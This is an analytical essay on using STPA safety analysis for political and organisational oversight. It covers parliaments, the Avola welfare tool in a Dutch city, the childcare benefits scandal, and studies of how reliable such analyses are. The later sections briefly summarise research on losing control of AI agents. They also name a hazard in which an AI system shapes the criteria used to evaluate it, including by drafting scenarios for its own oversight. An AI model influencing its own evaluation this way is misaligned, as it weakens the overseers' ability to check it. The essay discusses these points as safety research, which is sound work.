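An analyst can work out when a law would be "too late" by counting back from the date it is needed. Suppose agencies will start to use a new kind of model in three years. If parliament needs 18 months to pass a law and the agencies then need a year to prepare, parliament has to start within six months. These estimates may be wrong, but they are specific enough to argue about, unlike a complaint that parliament "reacted too slowly".

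A parliament's process model is more of a problem because the members don't share one. Suppose 100 members vote on a bill that would require yearly audits of fraud models. Forty think the models make too many mistakes and vote for it. Thirty think the models work well and vote against it. The other thirty agree with the first group about the models but vote against the bill because audits cost money. The bill fails by 40 votes to 60, although 70 members think the models make too many mistakes.

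It's better for an analyst to record the reasons of each group whose votes could change the result, because the single explanation "Parliament wrongly believes that the models work" would be wrong about half of the votes against. Better evidence about mistakes probably wouldn't change the votes of members who object to the cost. It could persuade some of those who trust the models, and eleven of them would be enough for a majority.

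### Voters, courts and watchdogs

A parliament answers to the people it governs, so control runs in both directions. A claimant whose payments depend on the law is also a voter who can help to remove the politicians who passed it. An analyst can draw her twice, once at the bottom of the diagram as a claimant and once above parliament as a voter. (Anyone who finds "control" too strong a word for what happens in a company will like it even less here.)

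Elections are a weak safeguard against harm that affects few people. The benefits agency normally flags 4,000 people wrongly each year, or 16,000 in a four-year term if no one is wrongly flagged twice. In a country with two million voters, that is 0.8% of the electorate. When they vote, these people also have to weigh taxes, schools and every other issue.

Leveson includes public pressure in her model of Ontario's water system. In the model, when oversight weakens, accidents become more frequent, the public stops pressing for less regulation, and oversight recovers. But the accidents can come years after the cuts, as they did at NASA. In 1999, Ontario's voters re-elected the government that had cut oversight, a year before contaminated drinking water killed people in Walkerton.

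Voters can also push a system towards a hazard. Residents of Walkerton disliked the taste of chlorine and pressed the utility to use less. The elected commissioners knew little about water and focused increasingly on the utility's finances. In 1998, an inspection found bacteria and too little chlorine in the treated water. The commissioners asked the manager for an explanation, accepted his promise to fix the problems, and never checked whether he had.

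Courts can overturn a decision at any time, but somebody has to bring a case and have evidence. An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies and usually can only recommend a remedy. Civil society organisations and journalists have no authority over an agency, so by the test for drawing arrows they provide feedback to those who do, including voters.

Ontario's ombudsman gave the government accurate feedback, and the government ignored it. For each feedback channel, the analyst should ask whether anyone has to respond. A rule that ministers must answer the ombudsman's reports in public within three months would make them give a reason for doing nothing, though it wouldn't force them to act.

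### A welfare tool in a Dutch city

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked some of these outsiders to help map the controls around a welfare tool. Caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use the tool, Avola, when they decide who is eligible for benefits. Avola applies legal rules that people have translated into a program, and legal experts check the translation. It doesn't learn from data. The caseworker makes the final decision.

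The city describes Avola in its public algorithm register, which lists 18 systems in use. The researchers wanted to know how much of the control structure an outsider could work out from the entry, and what people with different jobs would add to it.

Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, three on algorithm governance and one as the manager responsible for Avola. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman and two for civil society organisations. The researchers interviewed the city's staff and held a first workshop on the register with the other four.

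Six of the eight then joined one of two three-hour mapping workshops, one for city staff and one for outsiders. The researchers had drawn a first map, mostly from the register, and printed it on large sheets. Participants spent 40 minutes correcting it alone and another 40 comparing their corrections. The researchers then merged the six maps and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

| Group in the mapping workshops | What they added to the map | What else they contributed |
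|---|---|---|
| Civil society (2 people) | Complaints through the data protection authority, the EU AI Act, the civil courts and the ombudsman | Who took part in the risk assessments? Do these still apply to the current version? What do Avola's incident reports contain? |
| City staff (2 people) | The political bodies above the city's administration | An explanation of who commissions and approves Avola |
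| Ombudsman's office (2 people) | Counsellors and support organisations for young people | Do citizens know which data Avola uses? Which department handles requests for information? |

Each group mostly added what it knew from its own work. The ombudsman's staff added the least, and had doubts about the exercise itself.

According to the city's staff, the aldermen commissioned both Avola and the register. The aldermen rely on the staff's risk assessments to decide whether to approve a system before it goes into use. They report to the city council. The levels above the council are the Ministry of the Interior, the House of Representatives and, at the top, the Senate.

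Two details of this hierarchy need correcting. De Troya and colleagues describe the aldermen as members of the city's legislative body, but in Dutch cities they form the executive together with the mayor. The elected council supervises and can dismiss them, so approving Avola and holding someone responsible for the approval are control actions of different bodies. The Senate can reject a bill from the House but can't give it orders, so the two chambers belong at the same level.

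The analysis contains four loss scenarios, which can happen to the same applicant one after another:

1. The city's data on an applicant are out of date, and Avola wrongly recommends refusing benefits. The caseworker trusts the recommendation because Avola "only" applies the law. Disagreeing would also mean writing a justification for colleagues who check quality. The applicant loses benefits she is entitled to.
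2. She complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for her case. The city keeps no error statistics and may never look at complaints together. Nobody notices the pattern or asks the developer for a correction, so the same error affects others.
3. She goes to the ombudsman, whose staff ask how the developer turned the law into a program. The city sends its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. It mentions "legal tests" but doesn't describe them, so the ombudsman can't judge whether her complaint is justified.
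4. The ombudsman or a civil society organisation considers going to court, but needs evidence. The register says only that the city has carried out its assessments. A formal request for the documents wouldn't help much, because the rights assessment calls Avola's errors "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

These scenarios may not have happened to anyone. The researchers read the rights assessment and found no evidence that Avola had violated fundamental rights. They write that they couldn't have identified the scenarios from the register alone. This is convincing because the register contains none of the assessment's findings.

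The participants' contribution is harder to judge. Someone from the ombudsman's office raised the outdated data, and the civil society staff asked what happens to complaints and incident reports. But the last three scenarios depend on the missing error figures and the undescribed tests, points that came from the rights assessment. A safety engineer with the same document might have found much of this alone. No caseworker, benefits claimant, politician or Avola developer took part, although the first scenario is about what a caseworker thinks.

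The researchers call the fourth scenario "political pressure and the public sphere", but it is about outsiders who lack evidence. No alderman, council member or member of parliament makes a decision in it. The political level is on the map, but the analysis has little to say about it. The study contains enough material to go further, and an analyst could add entries such as these:

- The aldermen approve Avola while the rights assessment gives no figure for its errors.
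- The council sets a budget that leaves staff without the time or expertise to complete such assessments.
- Parliament changes a rule on eligibility and gives cities four weeks to update Avola when they need ten to change and test it.

The entry about the budget has some support, because the researchers attribute the gaps in the assessment to a lack of expertise or resources, based on an interview with one of the city's staff. One of their interview questions was why the city had put Avola into use without proper tools to evaluate and audit it. That question would have been a good start for a scenario about the aldermen.

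### When the law itself does harm

An analyst who leaves politicians out usually treats the law as fixed. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what this can miss. Parents could get an allowance for childcare if they paid part of the cost themselves. For years, the tax authority reclaimed the whole allowance from parents who couldn't show that they had paid their full share. A parent who had received €10,000 and paid €100 too little could have to repay all of it.

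The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. It criticised the legislature and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The legislature had passed strict laws with hardly any room for individual circumstances, and the courts had long upheld the strict reading. The highest of these courts changed its position in October 2019 and ruled that the law did allow smaller repayments. This ruling forced officials to change their practice without any new statute, which shows that a court can be a powerful controller.

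Some of the harm came from officials who treated parents as fraudsters without good evidence. An analysis of the tax authority alone could have found that. But an official who demanded the full €10,000 was following the law as the courts then read it. An analyst who took the law as the standard would instead have listed "The official reclaims less than the full allowance" as unsafe.

To find the harm, the analyst has to include parliament and write an entry such as "Parliament passes a repayment rule without an exception for hardship while small mistakes are common." This entry has to refer to a hazard, so somebody must already have listed "A family has to repay far more than it wrongly received." Many Dutch politicians wanted strict measures against benefit fraud at the time and might well have left that hazard off the list.

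### Whose losses count

In STPA, everything traces back to the losses that the stakeholders name. Leveson writes that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, "only a set that the system stakeholders agree is important to avoid". In politics, stakeholders often disagree about whether an outcome is a loss. The analyst, or whoever pays for the analysis, must then choose whose losses count. That choice is political, even if the analyst thinks of it as preparation, because it determines which dangers the analysis can find.

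Engineers have to deal with conflicts too. Train doors must stay closed away from a platform, but passengers must be able to get out between stations in an emergency. Leveson leaves it to the designers to reconcile these requirements. They can do so because everybody agrees that falling from a train and being trapped in a burning one are both losses. At the benefits agency, people may not even agree on that much:

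| Outcome | Who might call it a loss | Who might not |
|---|---|---|
| An honest claimant spends two days proving that she is honest | Claimants, the ombudsman | A minister who thinks checks always have this cost |
| A claimant keeps €300 that she received through an honest mistake | The finance ministry | An anti-poverty group |
| The agency publishes the rules its model uses | Investigators, who expect fraudsters to study them | Civil society organisations that asked for them |

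An analyst can list some losses without taking sides in a political dispute. Nobody in Ontario wanted bacteria in the water, though the government and its critics disagreed about how likely this was and how much to spend on preventing it. Listing losses without taking sides is hardest when one group's loss is another group's goal. If an AI developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to run, some researchers and companies get what they wanted, while others see an irreversible danger. An analyst who draws up society's list of losses for AI has to deal with both views.

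The analyst could take the losses from existing law instead of choosing them. The advantage is that elected politicians made the law and voters can replace them. But an analyst who uses a parliament's priorities as the standard can't find out what is wrong with those priorities. This approach wouldn't have helped the Dutch parents, whose loss was missing from the law.

Another option is to do a separate analysis for each group. At the benefits agency, the claimants' analysis would start from the harm of being investigated without cause, and the finance ministry's from money paid to fraudsters. Both analyses would show that someone must measure how many flags are correct, so the agency can introduce that measurement without settling the dispute. They would probably differ on when to suspend the model. Somebody would still have to decide between them, but only at the end, with the consequences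 of each choice written down. The cost is a more serious limit, because a group of people on benefits usually can't pay for an analysis, while a ministry can.

Participation gives the people concerned a say in a shared analysis, but in the Avola study the organisers made most of the choices. They selected the groups, drew the first map and merged the results. Participants worked on the control structure, and the researchers derived the losses and hazards afterwards. The losses in the published excerpt are denial of benefits, worsening system performance and inability to contest a decision. The excerpt doesn't list payments to ineligible people, although a city's finance department would probably have wanted them included.

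de Troya and colleagues suggest involving ombudsmen and civil society organisations because these already act for citizens and can make use of technical information. That is more realistic than expecting benefits claimants to attend a workshop on control structures. The city hadn't had the capacity to involve citizens in its own rights assessment. But organisations have their own priorities, and someone whom no organisation represents will still be missing.

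An analyst can also keep all the disputed losses in one list and note who disputes them, as in the table above. The analyst then marks any unsafe action that leads only to disputed losses, and elected politicians decide what to do about it. This seems the best place to start, because it takes little work and leaves the decision to people voters can remove. It isn't neutral, though, because the wording of a loss may affect how a reader reacts to it. "A claimant keeps €300 by mistake" and "The state loses €300" can describe the same event. The list also can't include objections from people who weren't consulted.

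The ombudsman's staff in the Avola study had a more basic objection. One said that their work was about "the human interest" and that the map showed a completely different way of thinking. The other pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. De Troya and colleagues accept that system maps can't convey the human story and are therefore unlikely to address the concerns of affected citizens.

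Adding counsellors and support organisations to the map would only partly solve this, because a box labelled "citizen" looks the same whether someone could lose €50 or her home through a wrong decision. Before listing the losses, the analyst could read some complete case files and talk to the people in them. In 2017, three years before the parliamentary committee reported, the Dutch National Ombudsman published an investigation into the cases of some 230 families whose childcare allowance the tax authority had stopped. Reading those cases would have given an analyst good reason to list the families' losses, regardless of the law.

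## How reliable and how useful the analyses are

Two analysts who read the same case files could draw up different lists of losses, and both lists might omit the harm that later occurs. Before the benefits agency relies on an STPA, it should know how much the results depend on the analyst and how often the listed dangers turn out to be real.

Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook, claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find, and much more. They add that in some comparisons, nobody told the analysts about an accident that had already happened, and only those using STPA found its cause. The older methods they name are fault trees, event trees, failure modes analysis and HAZOP, in which engineers ask how each part of a process could deviate from its design. These are engineering methods that few people would use to examine a board. Even if STPA always outperforms them,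 a board still can't tell whether it works better than an internal audit or a day of discussion among experienced managers.

The more detailed evidence is also mostly technical. Thomas's slides *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018) describe a blind test on a flow control system in a nuclear plant. The system had caused trouble in service although no component had failed, and STPA identified the problem. The aviation authorities' evaluation had a similar design and concerned engine software. The closest equivalent for management comes from NASA, where the group that used STAMP compared its own list of risks with the agency's.

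### Do different analysts find the same risks?

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment and procedures, have independently tested STPA and related methods. They often measure agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two analysts go through the same 100 candidate unsafe actions at the benefits agency. Each marks 20 as dangerous, and 12 of these are the same. Taking the first analyst's list as a prediction of the second's, there are 12 hits (H), 8 false alarms (FA), 8 misses (M) and 72 correct rejections (CR). The score is

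(H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)) = (864 − 64) / 1,600 = 0.5.

If the analysts had marked actions at random, they would have marked about 4 of the same ones and scored 0. The researchers regard 0.8 as acceptable, and to reach it in this example, 17 of the analysts' 20 marked actions would have to match.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA and two other methods for finding risks. They checked whether the same person got the same results on two occasions, and whether the results matched a reference analysis. People using STPA listed the most risks, but both kinds of agreement were weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly.

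That study compared analysts with themselves. The best available test of how far analysts agree with each other used CAST, the accident analysis method that shares STPA's theory. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners analysed a fatal collision between an Uber automated car and a pedestrian in Arizona. They used CAST, AcciMap (which is based on Rasmussen's levels) and the newer AcciNet, and repeated the work four weeks later. The researchers also compared the analyses of ten experienced participants with each other.

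| Agreement (Matthews coefficient) | CAST | AcciMap | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With their own analysis four weeks earlier (mean) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| With other analysts (median) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

CAST scored highest on agreement between analysts, but its score is about the same as in the example where 12 of 20 actions were shared.

A real analysis would probably do worse in one respect, because the researchers made the task easier by giving participants a finished control structure and a list of 17 causes. The participants only had to match each cause to a control or feedback link and classify the failure. The researchers expected lower scores if people had to draw the structure themselves, which is much of the work of an analysis in a company or a ministry.

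Only two of the 30 participants rated their knowledge of CAST as medium or high before the training. They had six hours of training across the three methods and one hour for each analysis. Skilled teams with several months might agree much more closely, and the researchers recommend testing experts and teams.

Agreement may also be lower for the upper levels of an organisation. The same paper summarises a test in which three teams used AcciMap in healthcare. The teams identified causes close to the physical work more consistently than organisational ones, and drew 15, 21 and 31 links between causes. This was one small test of a different method, but its results are consistent with the difficulties of drawing control structures for people. The paper also mentions criticism that CAST's failure categories come from engineering and suit social systems poorly.

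Carlucci and colleagues defend STPA but accept that other analysts would plausibly have produced different control structures and hazards from the same documents. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which let others check an analyst's judgements but don't remove the need for them. If somebody does check the judgements, this is an advantage over a discussion that leaves no record.

Thomas has also revised the fourth step, the search for causal scenarios. In his slides *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, he promises more repeatable results and "Less dependence on who is doing the analysis". This is a sensible aim, and researchers could test whether the new procedure achieves it by giving half of a group the old procedure and the other half the new one.

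An organisation can also use more than one analyst. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals performed poorly with that method, one of the two that Hulme and colleagues had tested alongside STPA. Pooling the individual analyses gave much better results. In the example above, the two analysts' lists together contain 28 actions, and each analyst alone missed 8 of them.

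Merging analysts' lists also combines their mistakes, as the CAST researchers warn. The agency has to spend some time reviewing each unnecessary entry, but a missed one could leave hundreds of people without payments. A second analyst who works independently therefore seems worth the money, provided someone sorts the merged list afterwards.

### Are the listed risks real?

In most of these tests, a "valid" analysis is one that agrees with an expert's. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared trained practitioners' analyses with experts' and again found a weak to moderate correlation for CAST. They want more research before people rely on such methods with confidence.

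STPA did better in a study of hazardous manual work, such as lifting. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods on an invented workplace. STPA matched the benchmark analysis best, with the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But a different analyst used each method, so the person who used STPA may have been the best of the four. This is a serious weakness, given how much analysts differed in the Uber experiment.

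An expert's list is also an imperfect standard. The expert may overlook the same danger as everyone else, or an analyst may find a danger the expert missed and have it counted as a false alarm. When Dallat and Salmon had specialists review the false alarms in their study, some looked like credible risks.

None of these tests followed an organisation to see which risks actually occurred. The blind tests on the engine software and the nuclear plant come closer because they used real problems from the past. These studies contain no comparable evidence for decisions by managers and politicians.

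### What the AI studies covered

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems that differ in how much people are involved:

- A Dutch tool estimates the risk of sepsis in premature babies, and a clinician decides what to do.
- A Canadian program under development sets insulin doses for people with diabetes automatically.
- Image generators turn text into pictures, which artists use to plan videos.

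The researchers had better access to developers than most outsiders do. For the insulin program, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. They concluded that all four steps of STPA apply to AI but need some adaptation, because some models are opaque and their capabilities can be uncertain. They turned these adaptations into a guideline called PHASE.

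The researchers also list four benefits, including finding hazards that build up from several small problems and tracing a harm to someone who can reduce it. They identified these benefits by reflecting on their own analyses, and no second group used another method for comparison. The case studies also did not explicitly include governance mechanisms within their boundaries. The study therefore supports using STPA on a hospital's sepsis tool, but provides little evidence about using it on the hospital's board.

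Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked at how an AI developer might use a model internally. He found both technical and organisational causes of hazards, including conflicting incentives. A developer that only tests its model would be unlikely to find the organisational causes, because the conflict is between people's goals. Mylius also notes that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of finding hazards.

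He is careful to conclude only that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and he doesn't show that a group of experts did miss them. He also worked from a published sketch of a safety arrangement, so he couldn't check whether these incentives conflict at any real company.

A third study, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), provides prompts for finding ways people could lose control of an AI system. The researchers try the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They write that their approach can cover failures of governance and organisational structure, but they developed the prompts for a single, simple control loop that is already in operation, and leave systems with no single controller for later work. Their framework also does not address whether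 anyone should train or deploy a more capable system. That is often a board's main decision about AI, so the prompts will probably be more useful to the people who run the system than to the board.

The researchers in this field also know each other. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both the Barrett study and the one by Carlucci and colleagues, and both papers thank Mylius for his help. This is normal in a new field, but it makes their agreement that STPA works for AI weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

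### Ranking without likelihoods

STPA doesn't give the likelihood of a scenario, so a manager can't tell from it which scenario to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas doubt that likelihoods make sense for software and people, because neither fails randomly. For example, a board under pressure to recover money may ignore bad figures every time it sees them, until somebody removes the pressure.

Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank their findings either. Nobody outside an AI developer has the incident records needed to estimate likelihoods, and the researchers thought invented figures would look more reliable than they were. They left the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incidents, monitoring volume and reviewers' workload.

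Managers still have to spend a limited budget on something. In the nuclear industry, engineers have developed a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees, but a fault tree needs a failure rate, and there is no table of failure rates for boards. The benefits agency could use rough ranges instead. Suppose its managers agree on these:

| Scenario | People harmed if it happens | Chance in a year | Average harmed per year |
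|---|---|---|---|
| The board misreads the accuracy figure | 2,000 | 5–50% | 100–1,000 |
| Regional offices use old lists during a suspension | 300 | 10–30% | 30–90 |
| A faulty update flags everyone in one region | 8,000 | 0.1–5% | 8–400 |

The misread figure ranks above the old lists wherever in these ranges the true chances lie, so the agency doesn't need better estimates to compare those two. The faulty update would come first in a ranking by severity, but on these figures it could come first or last. Before spending much on it, the agency should find out how often the supplier's updates have contained serious errors. The ranges are guesses, but other people can see and dispute them more easily than a manager's unexplained list of priorities.

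### What an analysis costs

Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. According to the published account, finding these defects at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. *Application of STPA to Subsea Systems* (Kim and Lundteigen, 2018) mentions an analysis of the US missile defence system that took two people three months. The system's deployment then had to wait six months while engineers fixed the problems the analysis had found.

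The fixes can therefore cost far more than the analysis. The flaws existed before the analysis, so this isn't really an argument against the method, but a manager with a deadline may still see it as one.

Both examples are technical, and analysing an organisation also takes up the time of the people in it. Suppose two analysts interview 40 people for an hour each, and one of them then spends three hours writing up each interview. That takes 240 hours including the interviewees' time, or six weeks of one person's work. A large agency can spare that much time, but a small charity would find it hard to. The interviews also go out of date as people leave and rules change.

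Mylius suggests starting with the worst losses and extending the analysis later. This brings results sooner, though the first version may leave out losses the organisation doesn't yet consider serious.

### Letting a language model draft the scenarios

Mylius argues that a systematic method lets language models do more of the work and leaves less for human experts. Going through 1,050 candidate scenarios, for example, is tedious work that a model could take over.

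Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to draft scenarios for each unsafe control action and a separate instance to group them into general types, such as delays in an organisation's procedures. They warn that this help can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee a complete list, so they present the results as candidates.

Grouping can also hide what matters most. "The safety officer needs a signature from the head of product" may end up under "procedural delay", although the conflict of interest is a bigger problem than the delay. A model's analysis also leaves out what employees would say only in confidence, unless somebody interviews them and gives the model the notes.

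People could check for gaps by writing scenarios for a few unsafe actions before they see the model's. Suppose they write 20, the model writes 40, and 10 are on both lists. If the lists were independent samples of all the relevant scenarios, there would be about 20 × 40 / 10 = 80 in total. The lists contain 50 different scenarios between them, so about 30 would be missing from both. The real total is probably higher, because people and models both tend to think of the obvious causes first.

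AI developers have another reason for caution. One hazard Carlucci and colleagues list is that an AI system influences the criteria people use to evaluate it. If a developer lets a model draft the scenarios for the model's own oversight, the safety analysis itself could create this hazard. It would be better to have people or another company's model draft those scenarios.

### Confidential results and dependent analysts

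The strongest evidence about organisations may be in files that their owners, including Leveson and Thomas's corporate clients, won't release. Published work therefore relies heavily on public documents, composite companies and accidents that led to an official inquiry. Companies are also more likely to approve publication when an analysis went well, so the published company cases may give too favourable a picture of STPA.

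Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker, and employees speak more openly if their words stay private. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures and give the full operational data to an auditor who must keep it confidential. An auditor could likewise publish how many scenarios an STPA analysis contained, how many the company confirmed, and how many it acted on. Outsiders could then judge the method without learning where the weaknesses are.

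The analyst's position is a problem too. The managers whose decisions the analyst examines often control the interviews, the documents and the fee. An analyst who wants another contract may describe the board's mistakes more gently than the engineers', perhaps without noticing. (This is the auditor's old problem, and accountants haven't fully solved it either.)

It helps if someone above those managers appoints the analyst, and if the contract sets the fee and the analyst's access in advance. For the benefits agency, the ministry could make the appointment, although its recovery target is one of the suspected causes. A regulator would be further removed, but staff may say less to someone who reports to a regulator. Readers can check whether the results include unsafe actions by whoever paid for the analysis. If a board commissions an analysis that lists 100 unsafe actions and none of them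 is the board's, a second analyst should probably examine the case.

### What a convincing test would look like

The blind tests on machines could serve as a model for testing STPA on management. Researchers would need organisations that had a well-documented accident or scandal, and could proceed like this:

1. For each of ten organisations, collect minutes, budgets, policies and reports from before the event.
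2. Give them to several teams that don't know what happened. Half of the teams use STPA, and the others are experienced managers or auditors who use their normal methods for the same number of hours.
3. Ask each team for the 20 scenarios it considers most important.
4. Have judges who don't know which method a team used compare its list with what investigators later found.

The limit of 20 is essential because a list as long as the MIT group's 250 risks would contain something close to almost any accident. If each organisation had 100 plausible scenarios and one of them happened, a team that chose 20 at random would include the right one in two cases out of ten on average, and in five or more out of ten only about 3% of the time. Experienced managers should do better than chance, so STPA would have to outperform them to be worth the effort.

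Such a test is difficult to run fairly. Teams might recognise a famous case even without the names, and a language model was probably trained on the inquiry report. Either could also infer the answer from which documents survive, since an inquiry collects whatever bears on the accident. Researchers could reduce this problem by requesting the same kinds of documents from every organisation, including some that had no accident. Including those organisations would also show how many alarming scenarios the teams find where nothing went wrong.

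Testing an analysis against future events would avoid hindsight. Analysts could leave a sealed list of the dangers they predict with an outside body and open it after three years. But a good analysis may lead the organisation to remove those dangers, which would make useful predictions look wrong.

Checking the conditions that a scenario describes is quicker than waiting for the harm. The benefits agency could suspend the fraud model for a day and count how many regional offices keep working through old lists. It could also show board members a report in which accuracy has fallen from 98% to 97%, and ask them how many of the model's flags they think are still right.
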